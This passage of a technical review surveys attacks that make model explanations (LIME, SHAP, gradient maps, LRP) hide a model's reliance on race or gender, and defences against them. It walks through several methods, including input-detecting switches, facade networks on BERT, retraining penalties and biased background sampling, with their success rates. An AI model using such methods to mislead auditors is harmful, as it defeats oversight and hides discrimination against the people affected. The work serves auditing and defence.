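| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME: sensitive feature moved off the top, one decoy | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP: the same, one decoy | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP: the same, two decoys | 67% | 71% | – |
| Agreement with the biased rule, LIME attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement with the biased rule, SHAP attack | 91% | 75% | 80% |

On COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, LIME failed in every case to identify race as the deciding feature. For one COMPAS defendant, disguising the model changed race's coefficient in LIME's explanation from −0.42 to 0 and the decoy feature's from 0 to 0.42. The model's decisions on real data were still exactly those of the biased rule.

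SHAP was harder to fool with two decoys than with one. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's requirement on the sum of the scores, which tends to spread them over several features when no single feature carries most of the information. Neither decoy alone determines the harmless rule's answer, so the score is split between them, and race can outrank them with a smaller score.

The SHAP attack also reduced how often the model discriminated. If the detector mistakes a real defendant for an artificial one, the decoy makes the decision, and a random decoy agrees with the biased rule about half the time. An agreement of 91% therefore suggests that the decoy decided about 18% of the COMPAS cases. This fits a later measurement by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, whose version of the attack applied the biased rule to 80% of real cases. By the same reasoning, the Communities and Crime model, where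 the attack always kept race from ranking as the top feature, used race in only about half of its decisions on real cases.

Counting outcomes by race would easily expose a model of this kind, even if it applied the biased rule in only some cases. If the rule decides 80% of COMPAS cases and a coin flip decides the rest, the model labels about 90% of African-American defendants high-risk and about 10% of the others.

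The attack on SHAP, which succeeds for 84% of defendants, is also likely to be caught by an auditor who explains many cases. Race stayed on top for the other 16%, so an auditor who checked 20 randomly chosen defendants would have about a 97% chance of seeing it on top at least once. A single defendant who asks for an explanation would have only a 16% chance. With LIME, checking more COMPAS defendants doesn't help, because the attack worked for all of them.

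The attack needs a fairly accurate detector. Slack and colleagues tested how accurate on COMPAS, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of artificial inputs caught with the share of flagged inputs that are in fact artificial. The attack worked poorly against LIME when the detector was poor, but LIME was very vulnerable once the score passed 0.8. Against SHAP, the attack began to work at about 0.45 and improved gradually, but it hid race completely only with a very accurate detector. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues repeated the experiment in *SHLIME* (2025) and found nearly the same pattern, with thresholds of about 0.75 for LIME and 0.5 for SHAP.

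A detector built for LIME did not fool SHAP, while one built for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An auditor can therefore reduce the risk of being fooled by not announcing which method they will use. Changing a method's settings helped much less. The LIME attack worked equally well across a wide range of neighbourhood widths. The SHAP attack, which assumed a background of 10 cluster centres (average records that summarise the data), worked equally well with 5 or 15. A background of all zeros made the attack stronger.

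### More realistic artificial records

If the attack works because artificial records look different from real ones, making them more realistic should help prevent it. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced LIME's noise and SHAP's cluster centres with records from data generators, programs that learn the patterns in a dataset and produce similar new records. The best of the three generators they tried used a random forest. They also tested IME, an older Shapley-value method that mixes the case being explained with randomly drawn real records.

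They then gave the attacker the same generators, so the detector could learn what the new artificial records looked like. The table shows how often, with one decoy, the explanation correctly ranked the sensitive feature first. The "ordinary" attacker prepared for the method's original sampling, and the "informed" attacker used the random-forest generator too.

| Method and dataset | Original sampling, ordinary attacker | Random-forest sampling, ordinary attacker | Random-forest sampling, informed attacker |
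| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME, COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME, German Credit | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SHAP, COMPAS | 43% | 93% | 20% |
| SHAP, German Credit | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 18% | 24% | 0% |
| IME, COMPAS | 77% | 77% | 75% |
| IME, German Credit | 67% | 60% | 64% |
| IME, Communities and Crime | 8% | 0% | 0% |

For SHAP on COMPAS, nearly all the improvement depended on the attacker not knowing about the new sampling. IME needed no repair on COMPAS or German Credit, where the new sampling made little difference. Nothing in the table worked on Communities and Crime. Many of its 100 features are population shares that must add up to 1. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think their generators fail to reproduce such constraints and that a detector can easily learn to check them.

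Small differences in the table mean little, because the results varied between runs. In a repeat of the COMPAS test, the figure for SHAP with its original sampling was 22% instead of 43%.

The good LIME results are also more fragile than they look. In the repeat, LIME with random-forest sampling ranked race first for 75% of the COMPAS cases against the informed attacker, rather than 100%. The attacker then raised the detector probability required to treat a case as real and use the biased rule from 50% to 60%. After that, LIME never ranked race first, but the biased rule decided only 28% of the real cases, down from 54%.

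A developer can get past a check that uses realistic sampling by discriminating less often. The informed attacker on SHAP, who kept race from ranking first in 80% of the COMPAS explanations, could apply the biased rule to only 43% of real cases, compared with 80% for the ordinary attacker. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja add that a few correct explanations are enough to alert an auditor. If race ranks first in 20% of cases, an auditor who examines explanations for 20 cases has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once.

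The generators also have drawbacks for the auditor. They need real data to learn from, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend that the law give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. The new sampling also considerably changed LIME's explanations of models that weren't built to deceive, though it barely changed SHAP's and IME's.

### Detecting the switch

An auditor can also look for signs of the switch in the model's answers. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) describe a way to do this in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*. The auditor collects real cases and the model's answers for them. For each artificial record that LIME or SHAP creates, the auditor finds the 15 nearest real cases and compares the distances to those with the same answer and those with the opposite answer. If the model applies the biased rule to real cases and the harmless rule to artificial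 ones, an artificial record's answer will often differ from those of the real cases nearest to it.

The auditor does the same for held-out real cases and subtracts one result from the other to get a suspicion score. In the SHAP experiments, honest models scored 0.00 or less and switching models scored 0.12 or more. Any threshold between those values caught all five attacks on the three datasets with no false alarms.

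For LIME, the unmanipulated COMPAS model scored 0.11 and the lowest-scoring attack, on Communities and Crime, scored 0.12. Both scores varied by about 0.01 between runs, which is as large as the gap between them. Carmichael and Scheirer could find a threshold that worked because they knew which models were manipulated, but an auditor with a new dataset would have to guess one. Unmanipulated models score higher with LIME because the copies it generates are so unrealistic that even these models' outputs for them look strange.

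An auditor can use the same comparison to repair an explanation by discarding the artificial records with suspicious answers and drawing new ones until there are enough. In most of the experiments, this returned the sensitive feature to the top. The exception was LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where race appeared more often in second place but not in first.

In these tests, the developer used the 2020 attack and took no steps to evade the check. Carmichael and Scheirer also excluded developers who use the switch only occasionally, and they cite work suggesting that infrequent manipulation is hard to detect. A developer might evade the check by choosing a decoy that correlates with race. The harmless rule would then agree more often with the biased rule's answers for similar people, which should lower the suspicion score. The explanation would show the correlated feature instead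 of race.

Chauhan and colleagues tried to strengthen the explanation with SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They reasoned that the two methods fail differently, LIME suddenly and SHAP gradually. On COMPAS, SHLIME identified race more than 80% of the time until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which the rate gradually declined.

That is weak evidence of protection, because LIME alone also resists detectors of that quality, and real attackers can build better ones. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, detectors for LIME's copies were 99% accurate, averaged over real and artificial records. Multiplying the scores may also let an attacker succeed by fooling only one of the two methods, because if an attack reduces race's LIME score to zero, the product is zero whatever the SHAP score is. Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME with the detectors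 made for LIME and SHAP and did not build one for SHLIME, which they acknowledge limits their results.

### Asking only about real cases

The switch can't hide discrimination when an auditor tests the model on real people's records, because the model has to discriminate in those cases for the developer to benefit. The STEALTH method in *Don't Lie to Me* (Alvarez and Menzies, 2022) relies on this. The auditor sorts real records into clusters and runs the model on one record from each, using between 32 and 512 records depending on the dataset. The auditor then trains a surrogate on the outputs and runs LIME on the surrogate, so LIME's artificial copies never reach the developer's model.

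Alvarez and Menzies compared the top features LIME gave for the surrogate and for the original model. When the original used the 2020 switch, there was almost no overlap on most datasets, including COMPAS. Without the switch, the median overlap was about 60%. This suggests that the deception did not carry over to the surrogate, but the 60% figure also means that a surrogate's explanation can differ a good deal from the original's even when the original has no switch. A surrogate can also rely on a feature that correlates with race where the original uses race itself. Alvarez and Menzies left other ways to disguise a model to future work. A developer who could identify the auditor's questions by some other sign, such as the account that sent them, could still cheat.

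### Shapley values on realistic data

Shapley values can follow the same principle if missing features take only values that occur together with the known ones, instead of any background values as in standard SHAP:

v(S) = the model's average output over real people who share the case's values for the features in S.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that these conditional Shapley values are identical for any two models that agree on all realistic inputs. A switch that changes only the answers for unrealistic inputs therefore doesn't affect the values, even if the attacker knows about the defence.

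They showed this with a census model similar to the one Begley and colleagues retrained to stop using sex. The original and retrained networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Standard SHAP gave sex a score of zero in the retrained network, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

Frye and colleagues also found that unrealistic inputs cause errors even when nobody is cheating. They made artificial datasets of 20 features in which outliers differed from normal cases only in how the first five features related to the rest, and trained models that found every outlier. A correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. With standard Shapley values, a quarter of the explanations did not do so at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds did not at the highest. Conditional Shapley values failed far less often.

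Conditional values have the drawback of also crediting features the model never uses. Suppose half of all defendants have race 1 and live in district 1, the other half have race 0 and live in district 0, and the model labels people high-risk by race alone. The average prediction is 0.5. For a defendant with race 1, standard SHAP gives race 0.5 and district 0. Under the conditional version, the district reveals the race, so v(race) and v(district) are both 1 and each feature scores 0.25. A model that used only the district would produce the same scores.

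Conditional scores can help or mislead an auditor. If a developer replaces race with district, the conditional score for race doesn't fall to zero. But if a bank's model uses only income, and men earn more than women on average, gender will also get a nonzero score, and the bank could truthfully object that its model doesn't use gender as an input.

A developer can also exploit how SHAP splits credit among features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that someone has to decide which redundant features to include in the calculation, and that this choice affects every score. In the example, adding three more features that match race perfectly would split the credit equally among five features, lowering race's score from 0.25 to 0.1 without changing the model's decisions.

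Researchers disagree about which version is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that dropping a feature should mean intervening on the model's input, so its replacement value should not depend on the remaining values. They think the SHAP software mostly calculates the right values, even though its theoretical justification treats them as only an approximation of the conditional values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application, because one version describes the model and the other describes the patterns in the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still described the question as controversial in 2026.

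*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap. It creates hybrids as standard SHAP does, then uses a classifier to discard those that fall outside the region of realistic data. Suppose a model uses race alone, and race and district match for only 80% of defendants, with the other 20% split evenly between the two mixed combinations. For a defendant with race 1 and district 1, conditional SHAP gives race 0.35 and district 0.15. The mixed combinations count as realistic under ManifoldShap, so it gives the correct values, 0.5 for race and 0 for district. If the two features always match, no mixed combination is realistic, and ManifoldShap gives each feature 0.25, as conditional SHAP does.

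Taufiq and colleagues prove that changes to the model outside the chosen region can't affect ManifoldShap's scores. In practice, the auditor has to learn that region from data, just as the developer has to learn to recognise artificial inputs. If the auditor's classifier accepts a hybrid that the developer's detector flags, the model will still give the harmless rule's answer, so the protection depends partly on which of them identifies real data more accurately.

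## Can gradient explanations be rewritten without changing the predictions?

The attack on LIME and SHAP works by detecting the artificial inputs that those methods send to the model. Gradient explanations don't need artificial inputs, because an auditor who has the model's weights can compute the gradient at a real applicant's data. But a gradient only describes how the output would respond to slightly different data. Two models can give every real applicant the same score and still have different gradients, because they can respond differently to data that no applicant has.

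The loan model shows how little effort this can take. Its score is income + 20 × man, so the gradient for gender is 20. Suppose the bank changes the formula to

score = income + 20 × (3 × man² − 2 × man³).

The bracket is 0 for a woman and 3 − 2 = 1 for a man, so every applicant keeps the same score. But the gradient for gender is now 120 × man × (1 − man), which is zero for both women and men. The whole 20-point rise happens between the two values that gender can take, where there are no applicants.

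The person who submits a case can exploit this weakness by altering the input slightly, and the developer can exploit it by altering the model.

### Altering the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for altered pictures that look the same as the original to a person and get the same label from a network, but have a very different saliency map. Their program repeatedly nudges all the pixels in whatever direction changes the map most, while keeping each pixel close to its original value. Of the versions that keep the original label, it then picks the one whose map changed most.

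They tested this on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with three explanation methods, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline (such as a black image) to the picture, then multiplies it by each pixel's difference from the baseline. The attacks worked on all three methods, though integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate. Even random noise that changed each pixel by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, left on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. An unstable map is therefore poor evidence of tampering.

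Part of the reason is the number of inputs. If a model's output is q(w · x), where w holds the weights and q is a curved function, changing the input by δ changes each gradient by the proportion (w · δ) × q″ / q′. When the weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, an attacker who shifts each of D inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes w · δ equal to ε√D. The factor √D is about 55 for a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels and about 388 for one of 224 × 224, so the same shift has seven times the effect on the larger picture. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset harder to attack.

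In this simple model, all the gradients change by the same proportion and the prediction changes too. A deep network combines many such units, so an attacker can change the units' gradients by different amounts while keeping the prediction steady.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe these earlier attacks as untargeted, because they mostly push the map away from the original. One version did aim at a chosen region, and moved the map's focus from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Dombrowski and colleagues went further and reproduced an entire map of their choice. They used gradient descent to find an altered picture x′ that minimises

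‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

Here x is the original picture, h is the explanation map, t is the target map and g is the network's output. The first term moves the explanation towards the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and γ sets the balance between them.

Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The gradient of such a network is constant within each region of the input space, so gradient descent has no slope to follow when trying to change it. To get around this, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus, ln(1 + e^(βx)) / β, during the search, and then tested the finished picture on the original network.

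They ran the attack on 100 random ImageNet pictures for each of six explanation methods, including gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance scores backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each target was the explanation map of another random picture. In one example, a picture of a dog received the map of a cat. In another, the map spelled out a message that the explanation had been manipulated. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals, their maps closely resembled the targets, and the network classified every one of them as before. The network's outputs typically changed by around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

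### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect with geometry. The inputs that produce the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient points at a right angle to it. An attacker who moves along the contour keeps the output constant, but the gradient turns as the contour bends. On a circular contour of radius r, moving a distance s turns the gradient by s / r radians. If the radius is 0.01, a move of only 0.031 makes the gradient point the opposite way.

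Their theorem puts a limit on this turning for networks with softplus units:

‖n(x′) − n(x)‖ ≤ λ · d(x, x′) ≤ β · C · d(x, x′).

Here n is the gradient scaled to length one, λ is the largest curvature nearby, d is the distance along the contour and C depends on the network's weights. The contours of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners. Softplus rounds these corners, and a smaller β rounds them more.

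The remedy follows from the formula. The auditor computes the explanation from a copy of the network that uses softplus units with a β of about 1, while the original network keeps its ReLU units for predictions. In the experiments, this largely restored the original maps. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradients of noisy copies of the picture, had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. Both methods were also much harder to fool when the attacker knew about them.

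Smoothing makes an explanation more stable but not necessarily more faithful, because the smoothed copy differs slightly from the network that made the decision. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the unsmoothed maps aren't wrong. Each map correctly shows how sensitive the network is at one particular input, and that sensitivity itself changes abruptly. On this view, the mistake is to read a map as a general account of the features the network relies on.

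### Inaudible changes to audio

The same kind of attack works on sound. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) attacked three detectors of AI-generated songs. A detector's heatmap shows which moments and frequencies supposedly marked a song as AI-generated. For each of 100 recordings, the researchers estimated how much noise the music would mask, then searched for noise that stayed near or below that level, changed the heatmap as much as possible and preserved the detector's label.

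Altering the recordings visibly distorted the heatmaps from LRP and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to highlight broad regions. An algorithm that estimates perceived quality gave the altered recordings median scores of 4.15 to 4.89 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 3.8 for an attack that ignored audibility. Dense rock and electronic music was easier to attack than classical music with frequent silences, probably because the denser music has more sound to mask the noise.

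Kitłowski and colleagues ranked the detectors by fragility but did not report the average similarity between the maps before and after manipulation, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. They conclude that detectors built on attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of a recording to each other, are easier to manipulate. However, the most resistant of the three detectors also used attention.

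Input attacks do little for a company that wants to mislead a regulator, because the regulator can choose the cases. Someone who uploads a fake song also gains little from a strange heatmap if the detector still labels the song as fake, although the heatmap might make a reviewer distrust the label. A developer who alters the model can affect the explanation of every case.

### Retraining the model

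In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) took three networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further to produce false heatmaps while still labelling pictures correctly. They did this by adding a penalty to the usual loss. One version of the penalty moved importance to the edges of the picture, wherever the object was. Another swapped the explanations for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both.

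The table shows the results for the version that moved importance to the edges. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the network's first choice is correct. The last three columns show how often each explanation method gave the false map on 10,000 pictures that the developer had not used in training. Heo and colleagues chose the threshold for counting a map as the false one.

| Method the developer targeted | Network | Top-1 accuracy, before and after | Grad-CAM | LRP | Gradient |
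| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | VGG19 | 72.4%, 71.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% |
| LRP | ResNet50 | 76.1%, 73.0% | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| LRP | DenseNet121 | 74.4%, 72.5% | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% |
| Grad-CAM | VGG19 | 72.4%, 71.5% | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet50 | 76.1%, 74.2% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | DenseNet121 | 74.4%, 73.7% | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |

Across all the manipulations, top-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, typically about 2. An auditor who saw only the manipulated network would have no reason to find its accuracy suspicious. Checking a second explanation method might help, since the attack on Grad-CAM rarely fooled LRP. But the attack on LRP usually fooled plain gradients too, so agreement between two methods is weak evidence that both are right. Swapping the explanations for the elephant and the fire truck worked about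 95% of the time when the developer targeted LRP on VGG19, and almost never on DenseNet121.

Heo and colleagues also trained a network to predict income from census data. LRP showed that the network gave high importance to race and sex. After retraining with a penalty on the importance of those two features, the network was about as accurate as before, but LRP no longer showed the bias.

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, tested this kind of concealment much more widely. They retrained networks on four datasets of personal records, including Adult Income and COMPAS, with a penalty on the gradient for one sensitive feature:

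new loss = loss + (α / n) · Σ |∂loss / ∂sᵢ|.

Here sᵢ is the sensitive feature of person i, n is the number of people and α sets the strength of the penalty. Although the penalty involves only gradients, the sensitive feature lost importance under all six explanation methods tested, including LIME and a version of SHAP. On Adult Income, gender's average rank went from 4.5 to 12.0 under SHAP and from 4.4 to 10.6 under LIME, where 0 is the most important. The effect also held for people outside the training data.

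Between 7% and 19% of the predictions changed, more than in the other experiments, and accuracy on new cases fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. An auditor who had the original model's decisions could notice a difference of that size, but if the developer retrains the model before releasing it, the auditor would have no original decisions to compare.

### A facade for text models

A developer can also leave the original network unchanged and add a second one that distorts the combined model's gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, train this second network, which they call a "facade", to favour no answer over any other but to have very large gradients for irrelevant words. They then add its outputs to those of the original.

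A wave has the same effect on the loan model. Suppose the bank adds 0.01 × sin(10,000 × income) to every score. No score changes by more than 0.01, but the gradient for income ranges from −99 to 101, which can make gender's gradient of 20 look small.

Wang and colleagues attached facades to versions of BERT, a widely used language network. The combined models gave the same answers as the originals 99% of the time when judging whether a film review was positive, and 98% of the time when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The first word had the largest gradient score in 8% of the reviews before the manipulation and 99.5% after it. The manipulation was less effective for question answering, where the first word had the largest score only 49% of the time.

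To test whether a facade can hide bias, they trained a model to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies. They removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that the model would rely heavily on gender. In the original model, words such as "he" and "her" had an average gradient score 15% above the average for all words. Adding a facade lowered their score to 56% below average. They had trained this facade for the film reviews and reused it unchanged, so a developer would not need to build a new one for each model.

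Inspecting the weights might not reveal the facade, because the developer can combine both networks into one larger network, shuffle its units and add a little noise to the weights that would otherwise be zero. Retraining might remove the misleading gradients, but it also changes the model. An auditor who then saw a different explanation couldn't tell whether it differed because the misleading gradients were gone or because the model had learned something new.

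Integrated gradients largely resisted the facade. For the film reviews, it ranked the first word highest 2.2% of the time before the manipulation and 2.8% after. A likely reason is that steep rises and falls cancel along the path from the baseline. In the loan example, the wave can add no more than 0.02 between any two incomes, however steep it is. Wang and colleagues instead credit implementation invariance, which Sarpong and Commey define as giving identical attributions to models that compute the same function. That seems less likely because the plain gradient also has this property, and the facade worked against it almost every time.

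This protection has limits. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original network to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 48% of the film reviews.

SmoothGrad did no better than the plain gradient here, and the facade fooled it for 98% of the reviews. Heo and colleagues found SmoothGrad much harder to fool in their image networks, where making a false map convincing lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the network's five best guesses) by about 10 points. Smoothing therefore seems less dependable against a developer than against someone who alters a picture, presumably because a developer can train misleading slopes that extend further than the added noise.

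Wang and colleagues expect LIME and SHAP to be unaffected, because these methods use only the model's outputs, which the facade barely changes. They recommend using several very different explanation methods, and leave open whether a single model could produce misleading explanations under all of them.

### Why training leaves gradients free

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that under broad conditions a model's gradient explanation can be manipulated without changing its outputs on real data. Suppose a model has D inputs and real data lie on a manifold with only d dimensions. Then for any target explanation, there is another model with exactly the same outputs on the manifold, whose gradient explanation has a mean squared error of at most d / D from the target. This assumes that the gradients are bounded and that all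 importance scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

Training data determine a model's slope only in directions that lead from one realistic input to another, just as a survey of the heights along a mountain road shows how steep the road is, but not how steeply the ground falls away on either side. In high-dimensional data, nearly all directions lead away from realistic inputs. Each picture in FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, has 784 pixels, and Anders and colleagues approximated the manifold around each picture with 30 dimensions. If the manifold really had 30 dimensions, the error would be at most 30 / 784, or about 0.04.

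Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the two models agree only on realistic data and so compute different functions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a developer can find the second model by ordinary training, but for some simple models they can write it down directly.

Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank whose score is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income runs from 0 to 1. Being a man instead of a woman adds 1.8 points, while going from no income to the highest income adds 0.1. The gradient consists of the two weights, so it shows that the score depends mostly on gender.

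With only these two inputs, the bank has no spare direction to exploit, so it adds a third, the tax that each applicant paid. Tax is always 0.4 times income, which means that 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing anyone's result:

| | Gender | Income | Tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
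| Added weights | 0 | 400 | −1,000 |
| Manipulated weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |

If an applicant has an income of 0.5 and paid 0.2 in tax, the last two terms of the manipulated score are 200.05 and −200. They add up to 0.05, the same amount that income contributed before. But on a chart that scales the absolute weights to add up to 100%, gender's share drops from 90% to less than 0.1%.

Standard SHAP would give a similar explanation. For an applicant whose income is 0.1 above average, its formula for linear models would attribute about 40 to income, −40 to tax and only about 0.9 to gender. The bank doesn't need a detector for artificial inputs, because SHAP treats income and tax as if they could vary separately.

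For image networks, Anders and colleagues had to find the manipulated model by training. They retrained networks on three datasets to keep the same outputs but produce an explanation map shaped like the number 42 for every picture. The similarity between the resulting maps and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical, including for new pictures. Accuracy typically changed by about 0.2 percentage points, and by up to 0.9 on CIFAR-10.

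A single retrained network produced misleading explanations under gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients follows a path from its baseline through unrealistic pictures, where training does not constrain the network's behaviour, so a developer who targets this method can defeat it.

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey treats such manipulation of attribution maps as well documented, although its literature search covered little after 2024. Similar retraining can falsify images that show what a network's internal units respond to.

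### Projecting the gradient onto the data

If the misleading part of a gradient points away from the data manifold, an auditor can remove it. Anders and colleagues propose projecting the gradient onto the manifold, which keeps only the part that leads towards other realistic inputs. In the bank's example, the direction to remove is n = (0, 0.4, −1), since no real applicant can move in that direction. The projection of the weights w is

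w − (w · n / n · n) × n, with n · n = 1.16.

For the original weights, w · n is 0.04, so the auditor subtracts 0.0345 × n. For the manipulated weights, w · n is 1,160.04, so the auditor subtracts 1,000.0345 × n. Both results are about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender is again by far the largest component.

The projected explanation gives tax a weight of 0.034, although the original model ignored tax. Conditional Shapley values have the same drawback.

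For pictures, the auditor has to estimate the manifold. On FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through each picture and its nearest neighbours in the training data. CIFAR-10 pictures don't have close enough neighbours for this, so the team trained separate networks to learn the manifold, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They say that estimating it for larger pictures, such as those in ImageNet, is difficult and takes a lot of computation. Where the manifold could be estimated, projection made the original and manipulated networks' maps look similar again. Attempts to manipulate the projected maps directly were much less successful than attempts to manipulate ordinary gradients, even when the false explanation was given more weight.

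Projection doesn't help with the loan model at the start, which adds the 20 points for men between the two possible values of gender. The model's only inputs are income and gender, so there is no redundant direction to remove, and the gradient for gender stays at zero. For features with only a few possible values, comparing the outputs at those values is more informative than computing a slope. Integrated gradients makes this comparison if the baseline has the other gender, and it attributes the full 20 points to gender.

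### Hidden reasoning or new reasoning?

A changed heatmap doesn't prove that an explanation is false, because retraining may also change what the network relies on. Heo and colleagues tested for this possibility on one of their networks, a DenseNet121 retrained to make Grad-CAM's heatmaps misleading. They disrupted 10,000 pictures step by step, starting with the regions ranked most important in a given heatmap, and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell.

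Disrupting regions of the picture in the order given by the original heatmap lowered confidence at almost the same rate in the original and retrained networks. Using the false heatmap's order lowered it more slowly in both networks than disrupting regions at random. This suggests that the retrained network still relied on the old regions and that its new heatmap was wrong. The test is good evidence for that one network, but the disrupted pictures are unrealistic, so a developer who expected the test could try to train a network to pass it.

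The evidence from Dimanov and colleagues is more mixed. They compared their retrained models with models trained on data in which the sensitive feature was held constant, so that it carried no information. The retrained models were more accurate, which suggests they still used the feature. Standard measures of unfairness rose for some features and fell for others.

But if the retraining had only flattened the gradient at people's actual values, as in the loan model, SHAP should still have detected the feature. The version they used averages gradients at points between each person and various reference cases, so it would have picked up the jump between men and women. The low SHAP scores and the number of changed predictions suggest that the retrained models did rely less on the sensitive feature, though they probably still used it.

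With a facade, there is much less doubt, because the original network is still inside the combined one and determines nearly all of its answers.

The bank's manipulated formula is harder to classify. It multiplies income by 400.1 and tax by −1,000, so its gradient accurately describes the formula, even though the two terms almost cancel for every real applicant. Either way, switching an applicant's gender still changes the score by 1.8 points.

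## Can an explanation mislead through the choice of comparison?

The bank in the last example rewrote its formula to make gender look unimportant. It could instead have kept the original formula, 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, and changed the people it compared each applicant with. With gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, the SHAP formula for linear models gives a rejected woman a gender score of

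0.9 × (−1 − average gender in the background data).

| Background data | Average gender | Her score for gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only men | 1 | −1.8 |
| Half women, half men | 0 | −0.9 |
| 90% women | −0.8 | −0.18 |
| Only women | −1 | 0 |

All four scores are correct. SHAP explains the difference between her result and the background average, and a mostly female background has a low average in this model. The bank could even defend a background like the one in the third row as a comparison with other refused applicants, if most of them are women.

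Gender would still be at the top of this bank's chart with a score of −0.18, because income can contribute at most 0.1. But in a model where other features matter more, the same change of background could move gender well down the chart.

### Picking the background to pass a test

An auditor can prevent this by specifying which group belongs in the background. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues showed in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) that a company can still manipulate the result if it picks the individual records.

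In their scenario, the auditor has the model's output for every man and woman and has found a gap between the groups. The company replies that the gap comes from acceptable features such as income. To check, the auditor runs SHAP with women as the cases to explain and men as the background, then averages the scores over all pairs. This divides the gap among the features, as Begley and colleagues proposed. For privacy reasons, the company hands over only a sample of records from each group, supposedly chosen at random.

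In the example of the ten loan applicants, the company can cheat by changing the background. Gender affects the decision only at an income of £30,000, and averaging over all 25 pairs gives gender a score of −0.2, which is the whole gap. If the company replaces the man on £30,000 with a second man on £50,000, the background still contains four approvals and one refusal, because both men get a loan. But gender's score changes to −0.1, and income gets the other −0.1.

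Fool SHAP finds such replacements automatically:

1. The company draws an honest random sample of women and computes gender's average score against each man separately.
2. It gives each man a weight, which is his chance of selection. It chooses the weights to minimise the size of gender's score plus λ times the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the men's outputs would have to move to turn the true distribution into the weighted one.
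3. It repeats this for many values of λ. A small λ hides gender better but distorts the outputs more. For each λ, the company draws 100 trial samples and runs the auditor's own statistical tests on them.
4. It keeps the weights that give the smallest gender score while the tests raise an alarm in fewer than, say, 10% of trials. It then uses these weights to draw the men whose records it will hand over.

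The auditor runs two tests on the outputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, and the Wald test compares averages. Laberge and colleagues set the tests to flag an honest company at most 5% of the time, and the measured rates were between 3.8% and 5.0%.

They ran 46 attacks on three types of model, with 200 records from each group:

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Median fall in its score |
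| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | Race | About 90% |
| Marketing (customers of a Portuguese bank) | Age | About 90% |
| Adult Income | Gender | About 50% |
| Communities and Crime | White share of the population | About 50% |

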